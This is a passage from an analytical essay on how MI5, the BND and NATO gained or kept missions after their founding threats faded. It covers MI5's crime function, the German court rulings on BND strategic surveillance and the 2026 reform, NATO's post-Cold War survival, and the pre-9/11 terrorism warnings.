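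Clarke left the police's powers unchanged. Officers would still make arrests and collect evidence, and he said Special Branch would lose neither staff nor money. MPs could question him but had no vote, because MI5's mandate to protect national security already covered terrorism.

MI5's history page, which Andrew wrote, dates the announcement to 8 May 1991 and the handover to 1 October 1991. Hansard's date for the announcement, 8 May 1992, must be right, because Clarke had only just become Home Secretary and Sheerman complained that he was making the statement on a Friday. 8 May was a Friday in 1992 but not in 1991. The handover therefore presumably took place in October 1992.

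### From the IRA to "serious crime"

In 1993 Clarke wrote to Tony Blair, then Labour's home affairs spokesman, to assure him that drugs would not be MI5's next task. *Turf war*, an article by the European civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, quotes the letter. Clarke wrote that MI5 investigated threats to national security, and that drug trafficking and organised crime did not amount to such a threat in Britain. MI5 would become involved only if they grew that serious, which he thought "most unlikely indeed".

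On 31 August 1994 the IRA announced a ceasefire, so MI5 might lose its main task for the second time in five years. Rimington argued publicly for a wider role, which put MI5 in competition with the National Criminal Intelligence Service, a police body that had begun work in 1992. A senior police officer asked why MI5 was offering to help now, when drugs had been a massive problem for years, and said that peace in Northern Ireland would make MI5's budget "very difficult to justify". The police had their own role to protect, but the question was fair, because the drug trade long predated the ceasefire.

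The *Security Service Act 1996* became law on 18 July 1996. It gave MI5 the added function of supporting the police and other law enforcement agencies "in the prevention and detection of serious crime". In his letter, Clarke had set the test that organised crime would first have to threaten national security. Parliament removed the need to meet that test by making serious crime a separate function, and the government did not have to show that crime had become any worse.

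The Act also changed the rules on entering and searching property. Until then, ministers could not issue the intelligence agencies with warrants against property in the British Isles for work on serious crime. Parliament kept this ban for MI6 and for GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and lifted it for MI5. The suspected conduct had to be a criminal offence and had to meet one of two further conditions:

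- It involved violence, brought substantial financial gain, or was the work of a large number of people with a common purpose.
- An adult aged 21 or over with no previous convictions could reasonably expect at least three years in prison for it.

The first condition, read literally, could cover a crowd of protesters who committed a minor offence together. The word "serious" in MI5's new function was therefore an important limit, but the clause that created the function did not define it.

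The police gained some control over how MI5 used its new role. The head of MI5 had to agree on how to coordinate the work with a serving or former police chief chosen by the Home Secretary. Statewatch's *MI5* reports that the Home Secretary chose Albert Pacey, the head of the National Criminal Intelligence Service. When the Act took effect on 14 October 1996, MI5 therefore had to work through the body it had been trying to displace. Some MI5 staff moved there on secondment.

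By the time the Act passed, MI5 was no longer short of work. The IRA had ended its ceasefire in February 1996, and that summer MI5 helped stop a plan to disrupt Greater London's electricity supply. Fear of having too little work may explain why MI5 asked for the new task in 1994, but it explains less well why Parliament granted it two years later. Once a proposal has reached ministers and a bill is being drafted, it can continue after the original reason for it has gone.

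### MI5 stops the work but keeps the power

MI5 seems to have given up its work on serious crime around 2006, when terrorism had become more urgent and another agency could do the crime work. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report* (2006), from the parliamentarians who oversee the agencies, said that the London bombings of July 2005 had diverted resources and overshadowed much of the agencies' other work. In April 2006 the government opened the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), which took over from the National Criminal Intelligence Service and the National Crime Squad.

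Some of MI5's old cases were still producing results. In Police Professional's *Shutting down criminal business*, ten months after the agency opened, SOCA's head credited "assistance from the security services" in the conviction of the London gangster Terry Adams. MI5's *Resources and Links* now names SOCA's successor, the National Crime Agency, as the lead on serious and organised crime.

When Parliament created SOCA, it had an obvious opportunity to repeal MI5's crime function but kept it. The *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* (2005) updated the clause by replacing the names of the two older police bodies with SOCA's. Parliament does not appear to have repealed the clause since, so MI5 could probably return to the work without a new law. MI5's withdrawal was therefore a decision about staff rather than a change in the law, which helps explain why it's hard to date.

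### The BND's longer list

Article 10 of the German constitution protects the privacy of communications, and an act of 1968 sets out when the intelligence services may override it. The act originally allowed two kinds of surveillance. One targeted individuals suspected of particularly serious crimes against the state. The other, "strategic surveillance", did not require a suspect. It let the BND screen international traffic for chosen search terms, but only to detect the danger of an armed attack on West Germany, which in practice meant an attack by the Warsaw Pact.

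On 28 October 1994, less than four years after the Warsaw Pact's members cancelled their military agreements, parliament passed the Fight Against Crime Act. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 14 July 1999* (1999) lists the five purposes that it added to armed attack:

- international terrorist attacks
- the international spread of military weapons and trade in conventional arms
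- the import of drugs into Germany
- counterfeiting abroad
- money laundering connected with the arms trade, drugs or counterfeiting

For these purposes, the BND could screen only wireless traffic, such as satellite calls. It could intercept cables only when there was a danger of war. But technology had made the old power more intrusive before parliament extended it. In 1968, the BND usually could not tell whose calls it was intercepting, but by the 1990s it generally could. The new act also required it to pass evidence of crimes to the police and other authorities.

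The judgment does not show whether the BND or the politicians first wanted the longer list. The interior minister defended it in court for the federal government, and the BND convinced the judges that arms trading, weapons proliferation and terrorism were serious dangers.

### What the court allowed in 1999

The judges accepted strategic surveillance for four of the five new purposes. They admitted that none carried the same weight as an armed attack, but found that terrorism, arms, drugs and money laundering threatened interests important enough to justify it. The method also had to be capable of working, which they considered an easy test. The BND's surveillance passed even though it screened large numbers of people and found something useful in comparatively few cases.

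The Federal Constitutional Court rejected counterfeiting as a purpose for screening, holding that it was neither as dangerous as an armed attack nor comparable with the other new purposes. The judges declared this part of the law incompatible with the constitution but not void, and said parliament could repair it by adding limits. Parliament later did so, allowing the BND to screen for counterfeiting abroad that threatened the stability of the euro.

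More importantly, the judgment limited what the BND could do with its results. The federal parliament could give the BND powers for foreign policy and defence, but not for fighting crime as such. Screening everyone's calls without suspicion was acceptable only because its purpose was to warn the government of dangers from abroad. The police could not have such a power, nor could they have the BND collect the information for them.

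The judges still allowed the BND to pass on evidence of crimes that it came across, because ignoring such evidence would also do harm. They objected to how easily the 1994 act let it share this evidence. The act's list of crimes included some of only medium seriousness, and any factual indication that somebody was planning one was enough to justify sharing. For past crimes, the judges required the same factual basis that the police needed for an ordinary wiretap. For future crimes, parliament had to balance the gravity of the harm against the strength of the evidence.

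The judges found several other faults. Neither the BND nor the authorities that received its information had to label it as coming from surveillance, so later users could not tell that restrictions applied. People did not have to be told about the surveillance if the authorities destroyed their data within three months, even if officials had already used it. The independent committee that approved surveillance could not check the whole process, and the judges wanted it to have enough staff for the BND's expanded work.

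The court thus measured the new threats against armed attack, the danger that had first justified screening. Although that danger had largely disappeared, the BND could keep all four purposes that passed the court's review.

### Cyberattacks become the eighth purpose

By 2015 the list had grown to seven purposes, and in November of that year parliament added an eighth, serious attacks on computer systems by foreign states, terrorists or international criminals. The official explanation was that the existing purposes did not adequately cover the new danger.

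The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024) explains how the screening worked by then:

1. The BND applied to the interior ministry with its reasons, its search terms, the regions it wanted to cover and the transmission routes it wanted to tap.
2. The ministry could approve up to three months of surveillance, covering at most 20 percent of a route's capacity. The independent committee had to consent.
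3. Telecommunications companies diverted the traffic to the BND, because most of it now travelled by cable.
4. Filters removed communications within Germany, using clues such as the country code +49 and web addresses ending in .de.
5. Computers compared the rest with the search terms and deleted whatever did not match. BND staff read the matches.

The government said the filters removed 96 to 98 percent of domestic traffic. At that rate, 20,000 to 40,000 of every million domestic communications the BND collected would still be compared with search terms. Nobody could say how many errors occurred over the whole process.

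The judges found this surveillance far more intrusive than the kind they had considered in 1999, because people now communicated electronically so much more. But they also gave more weight to the danger. They thought a cyberattack on water, energy, transport or hospitals could be as harmful as an armed attack, which they had not accepted for counterfeiting in 1999. They cited high and rising numbers of attacks from abroad, which is better evidence than a general statement that the world has become more dangerous.

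But they again found the law itself inadequate. No provision required the BND to filter out domestic traffic, although it said it did. The wording did not clearly prevent the BND from using search terms about the most intimate parts of foreigners' lives. Officials could delete their records before the people concerned learned of the surveillance and could challenge it. Members of the independent committee served part-time, and none needed experience as a judge.

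The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless kept the power in force until 31 December 2026 at the latest, on condition that the BND filtered domestic traffic and respected the limits on intimate search terms. The judges reasoned that ending it at once could leave Germany exposed to attacks that might come at very short notice. Unlike a sunset clause, this deadline required parliament to repair the power rather than ask whether Germany still needed it.

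### The 2026 reform

Parliament used the deadline to give the services much more. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag, the lower house, passed a general reform of intelligence law by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Deutscher Bundestag, *Namentliche Abstimmungen*, 2026). The governing parties supported it, the far-right AfD and the Left party opposed it, and the Greens abstained (Rath, *BND und Verfassungsschutz*, 2026).

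The evidence was more specific than in 1994. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) lists plots against German arms executives and a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport. Several planned terrorist attacks had failed only because foreign services, including American ones, supplied the decisive tip. The BND's president, Martin Jäger, said in October that Russia was waging a "shadow war" against Germany, although he saw no sign of a large-scale attack on NATO. The threat from Moscow, the BND's main target in the Cold War, was again a main argument for the service's powers.

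The reform lets the BND act as well as collect information. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the reform, gave the example of shutting down the servers of state-backed hackers. She said the BND would do this only when no other body could avert a particularly serious threat. This may create a new constitutional problem, because Germany's highest court said in 2024 that only an authority without operational powers to protect public security could conduct strategic surveillance. The court may now have to decide whether shutting down a server counts as using such a power.

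Oversight will move from the part-time committee to the Independent Control Council, which the government says will strengthen supervision. Clara Bünger of the Left party argued that oversight would get worse and that Germany was removing its historical separation between police and intelligence services.

Some changes also came quickly. Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, counted 707 pages in the July draft, and Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German section of Reporters Without Borders, complained that it had ten days to comment. It also objected that the draft dropped the list of permitted purposes for strategic surveillance. Three days before the vote, Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, reported that the governing parties had also proposed letting the domestic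 intelligence service investigate organised crime. MI5 had gained a similar task thirty years earlier.

### Who could refuse?

| Extension | Who proposed it? | Evidence of threat | Who could review it? | What happened later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI5 and the IRA, 1992 | MI5, according to press reports | Frequent attacks, including one on Downing Street | The Home Secretary decided; MPs could only ask questions | The transfer went ahead |
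| MI5 and serious crime, 1996 | MI5, before the government introduced a law | A long-standing drug problem, which Clarke had said did not threaten national security | Parliament | The work apparently stopped around 2006, but the power remained |
| BND's five new purposes, 1994 | Unclear | Serious dangers from terrorism, arms, drugs and money laundering; weaker evidence for counterfeiting | Parliament, then the Constitutional Court | Four purposes survived and one returned in a narrower form |
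| BND and cyberattacks, 2015 | Unclear | High and rising numbers of attacks | Parliament, then the Constitutional Court | The court kept the power in force while parliament repaired it |

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. A person who suspected MI5 of wrongdoing could complain to a special tribunal, and a commissioner reported to Parliament every year, but neither could decide that MI5 should not work on crime. German judges could decide that the BND should not work on a particular type of crime, and in 1999 they decided this about counterfeiting.

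The court's review was slow, however. Nearly five years passed between the Fight Against Crime Act and the 1999 judgment, and almost nine between the cyberattack law and the 2024 order. The court acted only because people brought complaints, which is difficult to do when surveillance is secret. It never asked whether the BND still needed the power to screen for an armed attack after the Warsaw Pact dissolved, because the judges treated that purpose as the only one beyond dispute.

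Neither British nor German law made anyone responsible for withdrawing a power that a service had stopped using. MI5's power to work on serious crime had no expiry date, so nobody had to argue for keeping the power when MI5 moved its staff to counter-terrorism.

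## Why did NATO survive the Soviet Union?

Unlike MI5 and the BND, which each answered to one parliament, NATO answered to sixteen governments in 1990, and its 1949 founding treaty let any of them leave on a year's notice. The threat it was founded to meet was also unusually clear. In Article 5 of the treaty, the members promised to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and they had the Soviet Union in mind as the attacker.

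Two prominent American realist scholars of international relations expected NATO to end with its enemy. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War*, wrote that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would both dissolve if the Cold War was really over. Kenneth Waltz made a similar prediction in 1993, and recalled in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that he had expected NATO to dwindle and ultimately disappear. Realists explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. In their view, an alliance pools strength against an enemy, so once the enemy has gone, the allies have little reason to keep paying for the alliance.

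Those who expected NATO to dissolve had historical precedents. Joffe, in *Is There Life After Victory?* (1995), pointed out that the coalition against Napoleon had broken up by 1822 and the one against Imperial Germany by 1920, and that the Soviet-American partnership of the Second World War lasted only a few months after victory.

Mearsheimer had also assumed that American troops would leave Europe, but many stayed. In a later essay, *Why Is Europe Peaceful Today*, he compared the United States to a night watchman whose presence kept NATO's members from fighting one another. Waltz conceded less, arguing in 2000 that his prediction had in a basic sense come true because nobody could say whom NATO now protected its members against. Stephen Walt, another realist, wrote in *The Ties That Fray*, published in The National Interest, that the formal structure might survive and even add members while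 the forces that had united Europe and America faded. It is hard to say what would prove the prediction wrong if an alliance can keep its treaty, headquarters and commanders and still count as having faded away.

### From Rome to Kabul

At a London summit in July 1990, NATO's leaders declared that they no longer saw the Soviet Union as an adversary and promised new plans for their forces. Waltz noted that the main European members announced large cuts before the end of that month, without waiting for the plans.

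In November 1991, NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept, the document that sets out what the alliance is for, at a summit in Rome. It kept collective defence as the core purpose, but shifted the focus from one massive attack to risks that were "multi-faceted in nature and multi-directional". These included ethnic rivalries and border disputes in Central and Eastern Europe, terrorism, and the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Johnsen, a former NATO staff officer who taught at the US Army War College, argued that the concept both took NATO "out of area" and prepared the way for massive force cuts.

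An *out-of-area operation* is a NATO military operation outside the territory that its members are bound to defend. Members had argued about such operations since the alliance began. *NATO After Iraq* (Scott, 1991) cites a study that counted more than thirty disputes over crises beyond NATO's borders up to 1987. Individual members had sent troops to some of these crises, but NATO never had.

In *Building a New NATO*, the RAND analysts Asmus, Kugler and Larrabee (1993) wrote that "NATO must go out of area or it will go out of business." They wanted the alliance to prevent wars to its east and south and to admit Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and possibly Slovakia. The line became a famous slogan, and people often credit it to Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. In a speech published as the Atlantic Council's *Congressional Perspective on the Future of NATO* (2009), Lugar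 called himself one of those who had urged NATO to find a new rationale, and repeated the slogan as his own argument. He gave no date, but he seems to have been using it in speeches by the summer of 1993.

Scott, a lieutenant colonel studying at the Army War College, used a version of the slogan before Lugar or the RAND analysts did. His paper of April 1991, subtitled "Out of Sector, or Out of Business?", argued that without an out-of-area mission NATO would become a hollow shell and collapse. That September, *Europe on the Rebound* in Air & Space Forces Magazine said the alliance would sooner or later have to stop "ducking" the question. Scott also mentioned that Manfred Wörner, NATO's Secretary General, had repeatedly discussed the option in the two years before Scott's paper, so the alliance's most senior official was already raising the idea before outsiders wrote the slogan.

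NATO's first out-of-area operations were in Bosnia, where war broke out in 1992 as Yugoslavia fell apart. Mearsheimer, though less accurate about NATO's future, had named a Yugoslav civil war as a distinct possibility in 1990. The alliance was unprepared for the work. *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (Wallander 2000) found that it had planned and exercised only for Article 5, and that soldiers and politicians in many member countries were deeply reluctant to do anything else. In 1993 NATO began to police a ban on military flights over Bosnia and to help enforce a naval blockade in support of the United Nations. It could bomb only with the UN's consent, and in July 1995 it failed to stop Bosnian Serb forces from capturing Srebrenica, a town the UN had promised to protect, where they murdered about 8,000 men and boys. NATO then began a sustained bombing campaign against the Bosnian Serbs,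 and after a peace agreement that November it sent some 60,000 peacekeepers.

NATO then expanded, inviting Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1997 and admitting them in March 1999. Less than two weeks later, the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia without authorisation from the UN Security Council, to stop Serbian attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. During the 78-day campaign, NATO's leaders met in Washington and adopted another Strategic Concept, which made crisis operations outside Article 5 an accepted part of the alliance's work.

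NATO invoked Article 5 for the first time after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Asmus (2003), in *Rebuilding the Atlantic Alliance*, complained that Washington had wasted the opportunity when its allies offered to fight in Afghanistan. In August 2003 NATO took command of the international force there. Six years later Lugar marvelled that the alliance was in combat 3,000 miles from Europe, but complained that some members kept their troops out of the dangerous areas. The Taliban retook the country in 2021. NATO has now survived both victory in the Cold War and defeat in Afghanistan, though Joffe had called victory and defeat the two deadliest moments in an alliance's life.

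### The forces shrank

NATO survived, but its European members' defence spending fell from roughly 3 percent of their combined national income in the late 1980s to roughly 2 percent a decade later. Wallander also collected figures on their armed forces.

| | Around 1990 | By the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| American troops in Europe | 325,000 | 100,000 |
| European members' troops | Cold War strength | More than 500,000 fewer |
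| Short-range nuclear forces in Europe | Cold War strength | About 80 percent fewer |
| Units kept ready | 70–90 percent, at two days' notice or less | 35–60 percent, at thirty days' notice |
| NATO command headquarters | 65 | 20 |

Voters therefore received much of their peace dividend while NATO took on new missions. If officials sought those missions to protect budgets, as Niskanen's model would predict, they failed. Even NATO's own command structure lost more than two-thirds of its headquarters.

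The theory does not fit NATO very well, because NATO's officials control very little of the money. Members pay for their own soldiers and equipment, and lend the alliance forces for particular purposes. NATO's staff could keep their posts in Brussels while the armies they coordinated became much smaller, which was tolerable for an official who mainly wanted a secure and interesting job.

### Did NATO's officials save it?

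In 1993 about 2,640 officials worked at NATO headquarters, and Waltz presumed that most of them wanted to keep their jobs. He compared the alliance with the polio charity later renamed the March of Dimes, and thought the charity had the better claim to have kept its purpose. But he also thought that member states decided NATO's fate and that officials could only help to sustain it.

McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, took a similar view of the officials. He argued that organisations have strong survival instincts, but that NATO survives only as long as its members want it to. Unlike Waltz, he explained the members' support by the many levels and subjects on which they dealt with one another through NATO. An ally that gave up the defence pact would have disrupted all of these relations.

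Johnston, a US Army officer and international relations scholar who has served in NATO missions, gives the officials a larger part. He explains NATO's history through "critical junctures", periods of crisis in which an organisation can change course, and argues that NATO's own bureaucrats played pivotal roles in them that other writers have overlooked.

Wörner's early advocacy supports Johnston, and so does a routine that one official described to Wallander. When the Secretary General's office wants a decision, it can send the members a memo saying that it will go ahead unless it hears an objection. Any government can veto the proposal, but governments dislike "breaking silence", so the proposals tend to pass, which gives whoever drafts the memo considerable influence.

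Other evidence suggests that officials sometimes resisted change. In 1994 NATO created the Partnership for Peace, a programme of joint training and exercises with countries outside the alliance, many of them former enemies. NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, was reluctant at first to share technical standards that it had kept secret from those countries for forty years. It gave way because joint exercises require compatible equipment, such as fuel hoses that fit another army's tanks. Members' armed forces, especially the American ones, also doubted the value of peacekeeping until the programme made it familiar.

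Johnston's account therefore explains how NATO changed better than it explains why NATO survived. Wörner could propose new missions and his staff could draft memos, but they could not have kept the alliance going if the United States had withdrawn.

### Naval bases and aircraft carriers

Celeste Wallander, who later became an assistant secretary of defence under President Biden, began from a weakness in scholars' usual explanation, that states keep an institution when this is easier than building a new one. This is probably true, but it can account for any institution's survival after the fact, and it does not explain why the Warsaw Pact disbanded.

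She proposed that an institution's survival depends on its assets, meaning its capabilities, rules and procedures. *Specific assets* serve one purpose, place or relationship very well, while *general assets* serve many purposes but usually not quite as well. Her example was the American navy in the western Pacific. Its bases there were specific assets because they could not be moved and the navy had built them for a particular rivalry. After the Cold War they would be worth keeping only if they helped with a new problem in the same region, such as China. Aircraft carriers were more general because they could sail to another ocean and work with other allies.

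Wallander sorted NATO's Cold War assets into three groups:

- *Specific to the Soviet threat:* nuclear weapons based in Europe, and large armies stationed close to the East German border at high readiness.
- *Specific to mistrust among the members:* arrangements that stopped them from planning their defence alone. West Germany, for example, could rearm only inside NATO's command, without a general staff of its own.
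- *General:* the council where members consult, the joint military command, shared logistics, and common technical standards.

She then derived three predictions and said in advance what evidence would count against each.

| Prediction | What would have refuted it | What Wallander found |
|---|---|---|
| NATO sheds its assets specific to the Soviet threat | NATO survives by using those assets on new problems | Deep cuts in nuclear weapons, forward-based armies and readiness |
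| Members turn its general assets to new problems | They try, but cannot make them work | The joint command planned and ran the peacekeeping force in Bosnia |
| It builds on its old methods for handling mistrust | New arrangements owe nothing to those methods | Enlargement and the Partnership for Peace extended joint planning and civilian control of armies to former enemies |

The results fit all three predictions. They also fit the simpler reuse explanation, and they add a way to judge beforehand whether an organisation will be easy to adapt. Like NATO, the UN and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), a forum to which nearly every European state belonged, had general procedures for discussion. But officials told Wallander that governments turned to NATO because it could also plan and command operations. One official doubted that Western countries could have acted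 in Bosnia or Kosovo at all without the common standards NATO had developed to counter the Soviet Union.

But her test has some weaknesses. The officials she interviewed were all Americans who had worked on NATO's adaptation, so they had reason to speak well of it. She spoke to them in 1999, when everyone already knew which assets had proved useful, and it's easy to call an asset general once it has been used for something new. She acknowledged that a single case, with no failures for comparison, could only be a preliminary test.

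By her own account, assets do not explain NATO's survival in the first few years after the Cold War. Officials agreed that until about 1993 it continued because of inertia, American leadership and a general sense that it must not be allowed to disappear. Its members did not yet have a new mission for it, but some wanted a hedge against Russia or feared a return to purely national defence policies. NATO's general assets became important when it could use them in the Bosnian war.

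Waltz thought American power fully explained NATO's survival. He argued that Washington kept the alliance alive to maintain its grip on European governments' foreign and military policies. In 1991 an American official warned those governments against forming independent positions on defence. Wallander replied that the European Union and the OSCE also grew in the 1990s without much American help. Their growth shows that institutions can grow without the United States, but not that NATO could have. One of her interviewees conceded that the US Air Force had supplied 85 percent of the mission in Kosovo.

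Together, the two explanations fit the record better than either does alone. The United States wanted to keep its influence in Europe, and NATO was the easiest way to do so because its command, bases and habits of cooperation already existed.

### Who wanted the new tasks?

Joffe argued that the new work served the institution. He compared NATO to a successful company whose market had suddenly shrunk. It could close, get smaller, invent a new product or sell the old product to new customers. He thought NATO was attempting the last two, through peacekeeping in Bosnia and enlargement to the east, and that both were mistakes. Members had agreed easily on deterrence because it required them only to maintain forces and be present. Intervention required them to decide repeatedly whether a distant quarrel was worth lives, and their interests differed. He wrote that NATO would go bankrupt if it operated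 outside its members' territory.

He argued that NATO could not act effectively in Bosnia, but it acted effectively there within weeks of the events he described. He also doubted that it would ever extend its full guarantee eastward, but it had done so by 1999. However, his warning about divided interests fit the later war in Afghanistan fairly well.

Other critics looked for the motive in Washington. Waltz observed that President Clinton gave major speeches on enlargement in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, cities with many voters of East European descent, and that American arms makers lobbied for enlargement because new members would have to buy modern weapons. Conry (1995) argued in *The Western European Union as NATO's Successor*, a Cato Institute paper, that the United States was clinging to a Cold War policy and that Europeans should take over their own defence. *America's New Deal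 with Europe* (Conetta 1997) quoted the former diplomat Jonathan Dean, who believed that without constant American pressure enlargement "would have died a natural death" in NATO's council.

NATO's defenders answered that other countries were asking to join. Lech Walesa in Poland and Vaclav Havel in the Czech Republic pressed for membership, and The New York Review of Books reported in 1995 that some post-communist governments were impatient to join. The popularity of the Partnership for Peace surprised most of the officials Wallander interviewed. NATO had offered to let partner countries watch its exercises, but they asked to take part and then to help plan them.

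Lugar gave the fullest defence in the Senate in June 1996, in a speech in the Congressional Record (1996). He called for a "double enlargement", with new members and new missions beyond the alliance's borders. He argued that two world wars and the Cold War had begun in Eastern Europe, and that the United States was always drawn into such conflicts eventually. Since it would defend Poland against an attack anyway, he thought it safer to say so beforehand. A RAND study had put the cost at $30 billion to $40 billion, spread over all the members and 10 to 15 years. He compared this with the $60 billion needed to build and run one American army division for ten years.

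RAND played an unusually large part in NATO's enlargement. Its analysts published the argument for enlargement, estimated the cost, and drew up the standards that applicants' armed forces had to meet. This resembles the help Niskanen expected agencies to get from their suppliers, although there is no sign that NATO's staff directed it.

Applicants clearly wanted to join NATO, but they were not yet its sponsors. The evidence about existing members is mixed. A 2022 article in NATO's own magazine says that Germany's chancellor, the British, the Canadians, the Turks and most other allies wanted to keep the alliance in 1990, but keeping it was a smaller decision than enlarging it. *Expanded NATO Membership "Ripe for Discussion"* (Shevis, 1993) reports that when Lugar returned from a tour of Europe in September 1993, he said most allies asked what the United States thought about new members. So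 most members wanted NATO to continue, but the United States did the most to decide what it would do.

### When the founding threat came back

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full invasion on 24 February 2022. NATO moved more troops to its eastern members, and that June its leaders named Russia as the most significant and direct threat to their security. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Defence spending among European members had stayed low throughout the war in Afghanistan. It began to rise after Crimea and rose much faster after 2022, and in 2025 the allies set a goal of spending 5 percent of national income by 2035, including 1.5 percent for related needs such as infrastructure. Pressure from President Trump helped to bring this about, but the return of the Russian threat restored the members' budgets after thirty years of new missions had failed to do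 so.

Joffe had recommended what he called downsizing, meaning a smaller NATO that kept to deterrence and could rebuild its strength quickly. He thought Russia might become dangerous again and that restarting an alliance would be harder than maintaining one. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 seems to support him. The joint command, the technical standards and the promise in Article 5 were all in place when it began, and sixteen governments might have needed years to negotiate them again.

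But an organisation can survive without staying ready. As Wallander predicted, NATO had shed the assets specific to the Soviet threat, and it now needed them. The last American tanks had left Germany in 2013. As early as 2009, Lugar said that representatives of the Baltic states had asked him whether the United States would really come if something happened to them, and he called for joint planning and more exercises in Eastern Europe. In the same speech he defended the war in Afghanistan, which was using up the forces and attention that such planning needed.

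A body like NATO is worth keeping if its upkeep costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose upkeep costs 1 unit a year, and that if the threat returned after the body had been dissolved, the harm and the cost of rebuilding would total 100 units. Suppose too that the body, being out of practice, could prevent only half of that loss. If the threat has a 3 percent chance of returning each year, the expected annual loss is 3 units without the body and 2.5 with it (1 for upkeep and 1.5 for the remaining risk), so it is worth keeping. These numbers are invented, and nobody in 1991 knew the real ones. Russia's later attack on Ukraine does not prove that the risk looked high enough at the time to justify keeping NATO.

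The calculation also assumes that keeping the body does not affect the danger. If the body deters an attacker, the case for keeping it is stronger. If what it does to stay busy raises the yearly chance from 3 to 5 percent, the cost with the body becomes 3.5, and closing it would have been better. The dispute about enlargement is over whether it reduces the danger or increases it.

Waltz warned in 2000 that enlarging NATO would strengthen the Russians who were hostile to democracy, push Russia towards China, and have no logical stopping place west of the Russian border. He noted that many Russians believed the West had promised in 1990 and 1991 not to admit former members of the Warsaw Pact. In 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, without saying when or protecting them in the meantime. Russia invaded Georgia four months later. Mearsheimer has argued since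 2014 that the West's attempt to draw Ukraine into its camp was the main cause of the conflict there.

Mearsheimer's opponents think Russia's leaders wanted to control Ukraine whatever NATO did. In 2021, when Ukraine had no prospect of joining the alliance soon, President Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. When Finland did join, NATO's land border with Russia more than doubled, and Moscow did not respond with anything like an invasion. Mearsheimer's supporters can reply that Ukraine matters far more to Russia than Finland does.

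Russia has not invaded any of the countries that NATO admitted after the Cold War, but it has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which NATO had only promised to admit. Joffe warned in 1995 that a new line in the east would invite Russia to absorb whatever lay beyond it. Defenders of enlargement conclude from the invasions that NATO should have admitted Ukraine earlier, while critics conclude that it should never have promised membership. Even if the critics are right about enlargement, it does not follow that NATO should have disbanded, because its members could have kept the alliance without expanding it.

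## Was terrorism a convenient new threat or a neglected one?

Terrorism was on almost every list of new missions that American intelligence officials drew up after the Cold War. In 1995 a sceptic could reasonably have called it another convenient threat. On 11 September 2001, hijackers from al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The attacks make terrorism the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that agencies invent dangers, but whether the earlier warnings were justified depends on what officials knew when they gave them.

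### The attacks and the warnings

Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, a political scientist's study of the CIA and the FBI before September 2001, listed the Islamist attacks and plots against Americans that intelligence officials already knew about. These were the main ones from 1993 to 2000:

| Date | Attack or plot | Al-Qaeda's role |
|---|---|---|
| February 1993 | Truck bomb at the World Trade Center, New York: 6 dead, about 1,000 injured | Unclear |
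| June 1993 | Plan to bomb the United Nations and two New York tunnels, which the FBI stopped | Unclear |
| October 1993 | Attack on American helicopters in Somalia: 18 soldiers dead | Helped the Somali fighters |
| January 1995 | Plan to blow up 12 American aircraft and crash a jet into CIA headquarters, which police in Manila discovered | Unclear |
| November 1995 | Car bomb in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia: 5 Americans and 2 Indians dead | Unclear |
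| June 1996 | Truck bomb at Khobar Towers, an American military residence in Saudi Arabia: 19 Americans dead | Possibly helped a Saudi group that had Iranian support |
| August 1998 | Truck bombs at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania: 224 dead, 12 of them American | Carried out the attack |
| December 1999 | Plans to bomb Los Angeles airport and hotels in Jordan, which officials stopped | Gave training or loose support |
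| October 2000 | Boat bomb against the warship USS Cole in Yemen: 17 sailors dead | Carried out the attack |

These attacks killed fewer than 80 Americans in eight years, so the case for alarm rested mainly on what the attackers were trying to do. The Manila plot alone could have killed thousands. Al-Qaeda's members had also bombed embassies in two countries at the same time, which showed that the group was becoming more capable.

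American intelligence took up terrorism before the Cold War ended, not as a replacement for the Soviet Union. Paul Pillar, deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center in the 1990s, recalled in *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer* (2021) that the CIA opened the centre in 1986, when the Soviet Union was still its main target. He said that the centre brought together officers from different agencies and specialities, and that nobody outside had to force the change. In January 1996 officials added a special unit to track bin Laden.

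The warnings grew more specific over the decade. The Director of Central Intelligence had named terrorism as a significant danger in every annual public assessment since 1994. In February 1998 bin Laden publicly called for attacks on Americans anywhere in the world. That May the FBI made terrorism a top-tier priority, above most of its traditional crime work. In December, four months after the embassy bombings, CIA director George Tenet wrote to his colleagues that "we are at war" with bin Laden and that he wanted no people or resources spared. He told senators in February 1999 that there was "not the slightest doubt" bin Laden was planning more attacks. By February 2001 he ranked terrorism as the greatest threat to national security.

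Tenet had a budget to defend, as James Woolsey did when he told Congress in 1993 that the world had become more dangerous. Woolsey's statement was too general to test, but Tenet predicted that Osama bin Laden would strike again, and al-Qaeda attacked the USS Cole 20 months later.

### Slow to move

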